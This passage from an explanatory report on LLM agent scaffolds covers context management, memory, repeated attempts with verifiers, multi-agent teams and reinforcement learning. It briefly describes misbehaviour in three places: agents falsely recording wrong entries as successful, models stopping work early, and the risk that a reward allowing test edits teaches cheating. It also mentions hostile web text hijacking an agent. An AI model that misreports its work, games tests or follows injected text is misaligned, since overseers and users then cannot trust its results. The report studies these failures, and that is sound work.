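One percentage point here is three problems, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The effects of the editor and the search tool are large enough to take seriously, at least for GPT-4 Turbo.

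### Two small tests from newer models

Two more recent cases are often used to show how much interfaces still matter. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists both in a table of gains from changing only the scaffold. It reports one as a roughly tenfold improvement on coding benchmarks, and the other as a rise from 80% to 100% after the number of tools was cut from 15 to 2.

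The tenfold figure comes from *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, a blog post by the programmer Can Bölük (2026). Many coding agents edit a file by giving the old text and its replacement, and the edit fails if the old text is wrong by a single space. OpenAI's Codex instead uses a patch format with strict rules. Bölük's alternative labels each line with its number and a short code calculated from its content, as in "2:f1". The model gives the label and the new text, and the scaffold rejects the edit if the line has changed since the model read it.

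Bölük tested 16 models on 180 artificial bugs, three times each, for about $300. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 6.7% with the patch format and 68.3% with the labels. This was the largest gain, and the patch format was the worst one for nearly every model. The labels did as well as or better than the more common replacement format for most models, and Bölük puts the gain for Gemini at 8%.

Bölük was testing a tool of his own. The bugs were tiny, such as a flipped true-or-false value, and the instructions named the function and described the repair, so the model had little to do except edit the file. The test therefore probably exaggerates how much the format matters in ordinary programming, where finding the problem can be the hard part. It does show convincingly that a model can identify the right change and still fail to write it in the required format.

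The second case, from 2025, is even smaller. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes an agent that answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. Vercel replaced most of the agent's specialised tools with one that runs shell commands, so that Claude Opus 4.5 could search the files describing the data directly. The code in the post lists 17 tools before the change and 2 after.

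Vercel compared the two versions on five questions. The old one answered four and the new one all five, so the rise from 80% to 100% reflects a single question. Average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds. The reported averages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the post, because the old version supposedly averaged about 12 steps, yet one of the five questions took 100, which alone would put the average at 20 or more. Vercel cautions that the simpler design worked only because its data files were already well documented.

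### Why one tool became nearly enough

*The minimal AI software engineering agent*, the documentation for mini-SWE-agent, reaches a similar conclusion from much larger tests. It says that much of the SWE-agent team's earlier work on special interfaces is no longer needed because models have become more capable. Mini-SWE-agent, the team's later agent, has a core of about 100 lines of code and a single tool, the shell. Each command runs independently, and the scaffold adds every output to the end of the context. The documentation reports a score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

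*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a popular and less minimal open-source coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent succeeded in 89% of runs, against 81% for OpenCode, but OpenCode led by 79% to 76% on SWE-bench Pro.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives some support to the idea that stronger models depend less on the interface. Switching among mini-SWE-agent and two other scaffolds changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and the weaker Inkling's by 7.5 points. Even with Inkling, mini-SWE-agent was not the worst of the three.

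Training is probably the main reason. GPT-4 Turbo needed help with long edits and noisy search results, but developers now train models specifically as coding agents, with a shell among their standard tools. Having only a shell is also less restrictive than it sounds, because a shell can start almost any other program on the computer, including search tools, tests and Python. Mini-SWE-agent resembles CodeAct in this respect.

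*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that the first few basic tools bring large gains, and that further work on a scaffold mostly improves things like safety and ease of use. This is an intuition, not a measurement. The claim probably fits programming better than, say, customer service, where an agent can't look up an order without access to the database.

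Mini-SWE-agent's simplicity also makes it useful for comparing models. *ProgramBench* (2026), a test of rebuilding programs from scratch, uses mini-SWE-agent because it has no handmade tools that might favour one model over another. But no interface is completely neutral. The first version of mini-SWE-agent read commands from the model's text, while the second uses tool calls, and scores from the two are not necessarily comparable, according to SWE-bench.

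### Where tools fail

Adding tools can make an agent worse, because the model has to choose among them and can easily confuse similar ones. Tool definitions also take up context before any work begins. GitHub found that MCP servers could bring the number of tools in its coding assistant into the hundreds, more than some models accept. It cut the default set from 40 to 13 and added software to select relevant tools. Success rates rose by 2 to 5 percentage points on tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though GitHub's figures do not separate the effect of the smaller set from that of the selection software.

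OpenAI recommends starting with fewer than 20 tools, but calls this a soft suggestion. Its newer models can search for a tool and load its definition when they need it. This saves context, but the model may fail to find the right tool, so clear names and descriptions still matter.

Agents that work from screenshots can misread them. A mistyped shell command usually returns an error message, but a click on the wrong button may produce another normal-looking page, and the agent can carry on for several steps before the mistake becomes apparent. Hostile text that an agent fetches can also mislead it, as in the attack on Comet, because a web page enters the same context as the user's instructions.

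## Context, memory and runs that last for hours

An agent's context grows with every step, so a long run can fill the context window and stop. It also becomes expensive, because the model has to process the whole text again at each step. Models also tend to use a long context less well than a short one, even when it fits in the window.

### A run that outgrows its window

*Context engineering* (He, 2026), an Anthropic guide for developers, measured this growth in a small example. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to compare eight species used in ageing research, working from eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. Its instructions were to read four, write notes, read the other four, write notes again and then write the comparison.

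| Call to the model | Tokens in the context | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,058 | Requested four documents |
| 2 | 166,043 | Wrote notes on them |
| 3 | 168,242 | Requested the other four |
| 4 | 332,821 | Wrote notes on them |
| 5 | 335,279 | Wrote the comparison |

The documents made up 96% of the final context. Over the five calls, the model processed about a million tokens of input, three times the length of the documents, because it went through the first four documents four times and the others twice. Companies charge for repeated text too, though usually less if their servers have stored it.

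The run finished because Sonnet 4.6 has a context window of a million tokens. With the 200,000-token window of earlier models, the run would have stopped at the fourth call, before the agent wrote any of the comparison.

### Why a long context lowers accuracy

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse on long inputs because they can't find the relevant part. They put the evidence at the start, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. With 30,000 tokens of input, the small model Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 out of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than without the essays.

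Blank spaces could have a similar effect. GPT-4o's score on school mathematics fell by 7 points when 30,000 spaces separated the evidence from the question, though Gemini's rose by 6. Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone hurts performance.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes this for finding a fact in a long text. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in the text and asked for the code. One model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the text had 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When the filler consisted of similar sentences about codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of the drop came from sentences that gave the river a different code.

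*Unable to Forget* (2025) similarly found that models recall an item's latest value less reliably when the context contains more updates to it. Coding agents face the same problem, since their context may hold several outdated versions of a file along with the current one.

Liu's models were tiny, and all the retrieval results come from one artificial task. Adding blank spaces also made one of the models much worse at multiple-choice questions, so length may still matter for reasoning. But newer models seem to cope with length much better than those of 2025. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 44.2% of a set of visual puzzles with about 99,000 tokens of context, mostly irrelevant puzzles, and 42.0% with about 790,000. That difference could be chance, but the test doesn't show how much the first 99,000 tokens lowered the score.

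### How errors lead to more errors

An agent's context also contains the agent's own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of these mistakes with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

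Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half its runs. Small chances of error add up over many turns, but accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. This decline was not just old errors carrying forward, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

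They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so greater size largely solved the problem of length, but it did not solve self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

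Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the models aim for a correct answer rather than a likely one, or that they treated each turn separately because the scaffold removed their earlier reasoning. Adding up numbers is much simpler than real agent work, where a model has many possible actions and can often correct itself.

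A later experiment came closer to an agent's work. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) interrupted a small model, Qwen3-8B, partway through games of ALFWorld, the text game set in a house, and inserted failed actions into the history without changing the state of the game or the number of moves left. A single failure lowered the success rate by more than 4 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, but by 1.9 to 3.8 points less, depending on the version of the test.

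Agents can also learn from errors within a run. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors when they had already dealt with one of the same type, compared with 47.5% when the earlier error was of another type. Some types may be easier to recover from, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies which errors the agent has already dealt with.

### Summarising and starting again

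The most general remedy is compaction. When the context reaches a set size, the scaffold has the model summarise everything so far and replaces the old text with the summary. In a second run of He's example, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced all eight documents and the notes, and the next call used only 5,635 tokens.

Summarizing loses detail. The summary kept all three central facts he checked for, such as the lifespan of a worm, but none of the three obscure figures from the documents' appendices. A developer can tell the model to keep every figure of a certain kind, but has to know in advance which kinds will matter.

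The timing of compaction also matters. He set it to start at 180,000 tokens, but the second batch of documents took the context from about 169,000 tokens to over 330,000 in a single step. A model with a 200,000-token window could not have read all that to summarise it, so its scaffold would have had to compact the context before the second batch arrived.

Tool-result clearing, which takes less compute, replaces old results with a short placeholder but keeps the record of each call. In He's example this held the context to about 173,000 tokens. The agent can fetch a document again if it needs to, so little is lost unless the source has changed or is slow to access. But clearing doesn't remove the model's own messages, which can also pile up.

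Anthropic found that compaction was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long programming jobs. As the context filled up, the model tended to finish its work too early, which the company calls "context anxiety". Anthropic's solution was a full reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty context and relies only on the project itself and a file describing the state of the work and the next steps.

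The habit largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the resets and went back to compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns more generally that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date. Some of the benefit of managing context well may therefore be temporary.

A summary can also be wrong, which is worse than being incomplete. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, took 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value into a plan. They edited the history, left the wrong value in the plan, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score was the share of the next few entries that ended up correct:

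| Change to the history | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| Added note with no useful information | 51% |
| Added note explaining the error and giving the right value | 66% |

Both the rewritten history and the truthful note contained the right value, but only the note showed that the plan was still wrong. The history can also differ from the plan when nobody has edited it. The 319 runs came from a larger set in which agents declared 1,074 runs finished, and 393 of those still contained a wrong value that the agent's record listed as successfully entered.

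These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that deleting failed actions from the history improved success. The results probably differ because the failed actions in their study had changed nothing in the game. It makes sense to delete a mistyped command that did nothing, but an agent that has emailed the wrong customer needs a record of the email. Manus, the maker of a general agent, goes further and advises developers to keep errors in the context, according to Agentic AI's *Context Engineering*.

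### Notes and progress files

An agent can also save notes to disk during a run. The notes survive compaction, resets and the end of the session, and they take up context only when the agent reads them. But anything the agent didn't write down is lost with the rest of the context.

Anthropic described a version of this for programming in November 2025. As AI Engineer recounts, a first agent turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. It also creates a progress file, a script that sets up the project and a repository that records every version of the code. Later agents work through the list and can learn from these files what earlier agents did. Anthropic preferred a structured data format for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

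None of this needs much technology. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani estimates that a programmer can build a working version in an evening, and that most of the work in commercial products goes into making them secure and easy to monitor and recover. Anthropic's later system for building applications, which runs for several hours, still uses files to pass plans and criticism between agents.

### Retrieval, skills and helper agents

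With retrieval on demand, the scaffold keeps a large store of text outside the context and the agent searches it when it needs something. *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (2026) tested how much text such a system should fetch:

| Text fetched per question | Accuracy | Tokens used per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 64.0% | 14,900 |
| 16,000 tokens | 69.7% | 26,700 |
| 32,000 tokens | 67.4% | 54,300 |
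| Everything available | 69.7% | 89,100 |

Fetching 16,000 tokens was as accurate as fetching everything, at less than a third of the cost per correct answer. The accuracy differences in the table are small enough that they could be due to chance. Retrieval can also miss relevant evidence. With only 4,000 tokens, the system found at least some relevant evidence for 96.6% of the questions but answered just 60.7% of them correctly.

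Skill documents are written instructions for a particular kind of job. At the start of a run, the context contains only each skill's name and a short description, and the agent opens the full document when a task needs it. Guo and colleagues call this progressive skill disclosure. The online shop might have one skill for refunds and another for damaged parcels. Skill documents supply each organisation's own procedures, which models lack according to 01.me (2025), a summary of talks by Anthropic staff. However, the agent may fail to open the right skill or may follow an outdated one.

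An agent can also hand part of a job to a helper agent that starts with an empty context. The helper may use tens of thousands of tokens to search through documents but typically returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000, according to The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026). The main agent never sees the rest, so it can't easily notice if the helper has missed something. Another reason to use helpers is to apply more computation to a problem.

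### What memory adds to a fixed model

He tested the value of notes by running the same follow-up task with and without them. In an earlier session, an agent had read four of the eight documents and saved about 3,000 tokens of notes. A new agent then had to write about all eight species. With the notes, it read only the remaining four documents and its context peaked at 172,623 tokens. Without them, it read all eight and its context peaked at 333,977. He ran each version once and did not compare the quality of the answers, so the test shows that the notes saved tokens, but not that they made the agent more capable.

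*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) gives better evidence of improvement. In its method, an agent repairs a mistake, writes down a lesson and uses it when the task comes up again. The test used 185 tasks from GAIA and two other sets, all of which the agent had previously failed. The agent faced each task three times, with up to two full attempts each time. With lessons, it succeeded all three times on 18.9% of the tasks, compared with 9.7% when it simply retried.

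Both versions had the same number of attempts, so extra attempts don't explain the gain. Lessons also made repairs last longer. Of the tasks it had repaired once, the agent with lessons still solved 67.3% through the third meeting, compared with 42.9% for the agent without them. But the tasks were the same each time, and the lessons may not help with new ones.

More memory can make agents perform worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports that performance collapsed when a model repeatedly rewrote its notes into general lessons. A test with irrelevant puzzles ruled out length as the cause, so the remaining explanation is the quality of the lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) finds that records of past runs can also lead agents to repeat old errors.

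None of these methods changes the model's weights. If the shop's agent discovers that the discount and the gift card share a line of code, that knowledge lasts only as long as the text that contains it, and it helps only if the text is in the context when the agent needs it. But the programmer can read the text, correct a false lesson in it, or give it to a different model.

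## Repeated attempts, checking and teams of agents

Good notes help an agent get further in one long run. A developer can also spend more computation on each task by having the same model make several attempts or by dividing the work among copies of it. None of these methods changes the weights, so they all count as improvement in the strict sense. The gain from the extra computation depends mostly on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one and whether the task splits into separate parts.

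### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Software usually picks a model's tokens partly at random, so two runs with the same instructions can go differently. Suppose an agent has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore:

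pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.3 and k is 5, all five attempts fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so pass@5 is 83%. (The chance that all five succeed, pass^5, is only 0.2%.)

Real gains are usually smaller, because an agent's attempts at a task tend to fail for the same reasons. An agent that scores 30% on a test might have a 30% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve 30% of the tasks and never the rest. In the second case, five attempts at each task still give a score of 30%. Most agents fall between these two cases.

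*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this on SWE-bench Lite, the set of real software problems that the SWE-agent team also used. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. If each attempt had had a 15.9% chance of success on every problem, five attempts would have solved 58%.

For this reason, researchers calculate pass@k separately for each task and then average the results. They make N attempts at a task, count the number C that succeed, and work out what share of all possible sets of k attempts contains at least one success:

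pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

For example, if one attempt in ten succeeded, a random five of the ten would include it half the time, so pass@5 is 50%.

Even with this limitation, the gains were large. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved more problems than one attempt by GPT-4o (24.0%) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.7%), at less than a third of the price. On several tests, each tenfold increase in attempts added roughly the same number of percentage points over a wide range. But repetition only helps if the model has some chance of success. On programming contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, while all the models in the older Pythia family still scored zero.

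### When tests accept wrong answers

A high pass@k means that at least one of the k attempts is probably right, but a user needs to know which one. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new bug rarely has tests that thorough. The shop's agent, for instance, first produced a repair that passed the discount test but broke the gift-card rule, and a scaffold that ran only the discount test would have kept it.

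Suppose that each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct and passing the tests, and a 10% chance of being wrong and passing anyway. If the scaffold keeps trying until something passes, the answer it accepts has a 75% chance of being correct (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1)). More attempts cannot raise that figure. With a limit of five attempts, the user gets a correct answer 69% of the time, a wrong one 23% of the time and nothing 8% of the time, although pass@5 is 83%.

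Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each set's original tests to accept or reject solutions, and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted solutions were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the original tests. Several of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

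Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct answer a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. Even when making extra attempts carried no penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10. If the penalty for a wrong answer was greater than 1, the best number could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model. Extra attempts eventually do harm because the tasks still unsolved tend to be the hard ones, and a solution that finally passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

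The tasks were simple, the models were from 2024, and most of the effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests. Better tests would raise the limit on what repeated attempts can achieve. The strictest tests are proof checkers, programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows. With a proof checker, a developer can keep making attempts until the budget runs out, which is one reason mathematics suits this approach so well.

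### Votes and judges

If there are no tests, the scaffold can take the most common answer. This works when the model is right more often than it makes any one mistake, but it lowers accuracy when the model has a consistent misconception. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will be right 83% of the time, but the majority will be right only 16% of the time. Voting also requires answers that software can match, and two correct fixes to a program are rarely identical.

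Brown and colleagues found a similar gap in mathematics problems that had no automatic check. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. They tried choosing the final answer by majority vote and with reward models, which are trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from either method was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. Nearly all the new correct answers were too rare to win a vote, and the reward models did not pick them out.

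A general-purpose model can also act as the judge. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised pass@k by about half. The models then judged their own runs one at a time, compared them in pairs, or took a vote. All three methods fell short of pass@k, and some got worse with more attempts.

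GPT-5 generally judged the models' work no better than the models did themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that a model can follow its own way of working more easily. Another possible reason is that they scored the one-at-a-time judgements only on correct runs. A judge that approved every run would have scored perfectly, so GPT-5 may have lost points for being strict.

Judges have probably improved since then. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a judging model picks better among long agent runs when it uses a finer scale, scores each run several times and considers each criterion separately. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applied this method to 36 command-line tasks, each with five runs, some successful and some failed. But the median gap between scores was only 0.049, and 14 of the 36 gaps were below 0.02, so a small error by the judge could change which run it picks.

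A developer could make one run longer instead of choosing between several. Li and colleagues also tested this, by telling agents to continue whenever they tried to stop. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the last clear gain came at 112,000 tokens of context. Some agents found the right answer in a short run and a wrong one in a longer run, partly by chance and partly because the longer history hindered them.

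### Anthropic's research team

Copies of a model can also divide a task among themselves. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the best-known example from 2025, the research feature in Claude. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan outside its context window in case the window overflows. It then starts helper agents, typically three to five, and gives each one part of the question. The helpers search at the same time, each in its own context, and report what they find. The lead agent then either starts more helpers or writes the answer, and a separate agent adds the citations at the end.

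On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. Searching in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

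However, the team used far more computation. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

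We therefore can't tell from the 90.2% figure whether a team makes better use of a given token budget. A single agent might have filled its context before it could use four times as many tokens, in which case the team's separate contexts were a real advantage. Even so, Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7 did.

Dividing the work also caused new kinds of failure. Early versions started 50 helpers for simple questions. When the lead agent gave only a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic fixed much of this by prompting the lead agent to set clear boundaries for each helper and to use only one agent for simple facts.

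### Teams on the same budget as one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single model and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens. The questions required the models to combine several facts. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and passed them along a line of workers. In the debate team, two workers answered separately and then criticised each other. These are average scores across four models and two tests:

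| Reasoning tokens allowed | One model | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams led only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At every larger limit, the single model was the best or not clearly worse than the best.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason. Workers derive their messages from the original context, so the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does, and may contain less. In symbols, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where Y is the answer, C is the context, M is the messages, and I is the amount of information that one variable gives about another.

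This argument depends on the single model making full use of its context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single model. The argument also depends on the workers learning nothing new. They learned nothing new in this experiment because none of the systems had tools, but Anthropic's helpers read web pages that were not in the lead agent's context. The experiment is therefore good evidence against splitting a chain of reasoning among agents, but weak evidence about splitting a search.

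Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did test agents with tools. They compared one agent with four kinds of team on six tests, using up to nine models and the same maximum number of steps in total. The teams differed in whether they had a lead agent and whether the workers could talk to one another. The scores are averages over the models:

| Test | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
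|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information) | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

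Across all the tests and team designs, using a team changed results by an average of −0.3%. Picking the best of four teams after seeing the results makes teams look slightly better than they are, and the two coding tests used only 20 tasks each, so their small differences are weak evidence. The gain in finance and the loss in planning are much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, because WorkBench is an exception in their own data, and the statistical model behind the threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in scores that weren't used to fit it. If the threshold does hold, teams will become less useful on any given test as models improve.

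### Which tasks divide well

In the finance test, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. Each part made sense without the others, and the lead agent combined the findings. The task of listing board members could be divided in the same way, and it involved more text than one context could comfortably hold.

The planning test had the opposite structure. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed doing. The agents then used much of their budget on messages to each other.

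Programming is usually more like planning than finance. Anthropic judged in 2025 that most coding has fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does. If the online shop gave the discount to one agent and the gift card to another, both might rewrite the line of code that the two offers share without seeing each other's change. Teams of agents are much better suited to fixing separate bugs in separate files.

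A reviewer can help even when the work can't be divided. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5 give feedback to agents using Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agents' scores rose, most of all in coding. Some of that gain came from GPT-5 being the stronger model. Kim and colleagues estimate the extra work from coordination errors at a factor of 17.2 when workers' results were simply joined together and 4.4 when a lead agent checked them. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

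### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In the largest published example of teamwork, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in September 2026. They proved that, under the standard equations of fluid flow, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and took 88 hours. The work on this problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens and cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

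OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems, gave them that solution, and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

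The run shows that a very large team of agents can make progress on a single hard problem, but not how much of that progress came from teamwork. The agents used a new internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version partway through. People also chose which problem to concentrate on and when to share ideas between groups. To measure what the team added, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same number of tokens with fewer agents, or run GPT-6 Astra in the same team. OpenAI's account includes neither comparison.

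## Further training of the same base model

OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through its work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Such training changes the weights, so it counts as improving an agent only in the wider sense. Since 2025, the most important form has been reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

### How the training works

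Suppose a developer wants to train the model behind the online shop's agent to repair software. The training software repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task, such as the failing discount test.
2. A verifier scores each attempt. Here it runs all the shop's tests and gives 1 if they pass and 0 if any fails.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for that task.
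4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become slightly more likely, and those in below-average attempts slightly less likely.

A common version of this method, GRPO, calculates how strongly to reinforce attempt i from its score r_i and the scores of the whole group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, A_i is +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If only one passes, its A_i is +3.87, so a rare success has more influence. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

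The model doesn't need to be shown a correct solution, but the verifier has to accept only correct ones. If the verifier rewarded the shop's agent for editing the test instead of fixing the code, the model would become more likely to cheat on other tasks too.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides the best-documented case, because it published which base model it started from. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly web pages and books. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training this model with reinforcement learning alone to produce R1-Zero. The model answered questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question.

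On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's score on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative methods, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and a required format. Part of the gain therefore came from using more computation on each question. The further training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation that went into the base model, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

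R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained the finished product, R1, on a few thousand readable examples first, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Most of these were correct solutions that an earlier version of the model had written.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
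| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |

Reinforcement learning alone produced nearly all of the gain in mathematics. The later stages mainly made the model more useful for other work, but also made it somewhat worse at science.

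R1 was still a poor agent. It could not use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek reports that it was not much better than the ordinary V3 assistant at software engineering tasks. The company had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because software tests take a long time to run, which slows training.

### Training on tasks with many steps

DeepSeek addressed this gap in a later model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It trained the model on about 85,000 agent tasks, including 50,275 in web search and 24,667 in software repair. The repair tasks came from GitHub, and DeepSeek kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. A verifier like this would have rejected the shop agent's first repair.

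For more general work, DeepSeek had an agent invent the tasks. The agent filled a database with information from the web, wrote tools for reading it, and wrote a task with a solution and a program to check answers. It then made the task harder step by step. One task was to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels or restaurants, and with a meal budget that depended on the price of the second night's hotel. A valid plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

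To see whether these invented tasks taught anything general, DeepSeek trained one version of the model on them alone. That version improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use, set in environments it had not seen in training. A version trained only on search and coding did not improve on the same tests. This suggests that the variety of tasks matters as well as the amount of training.

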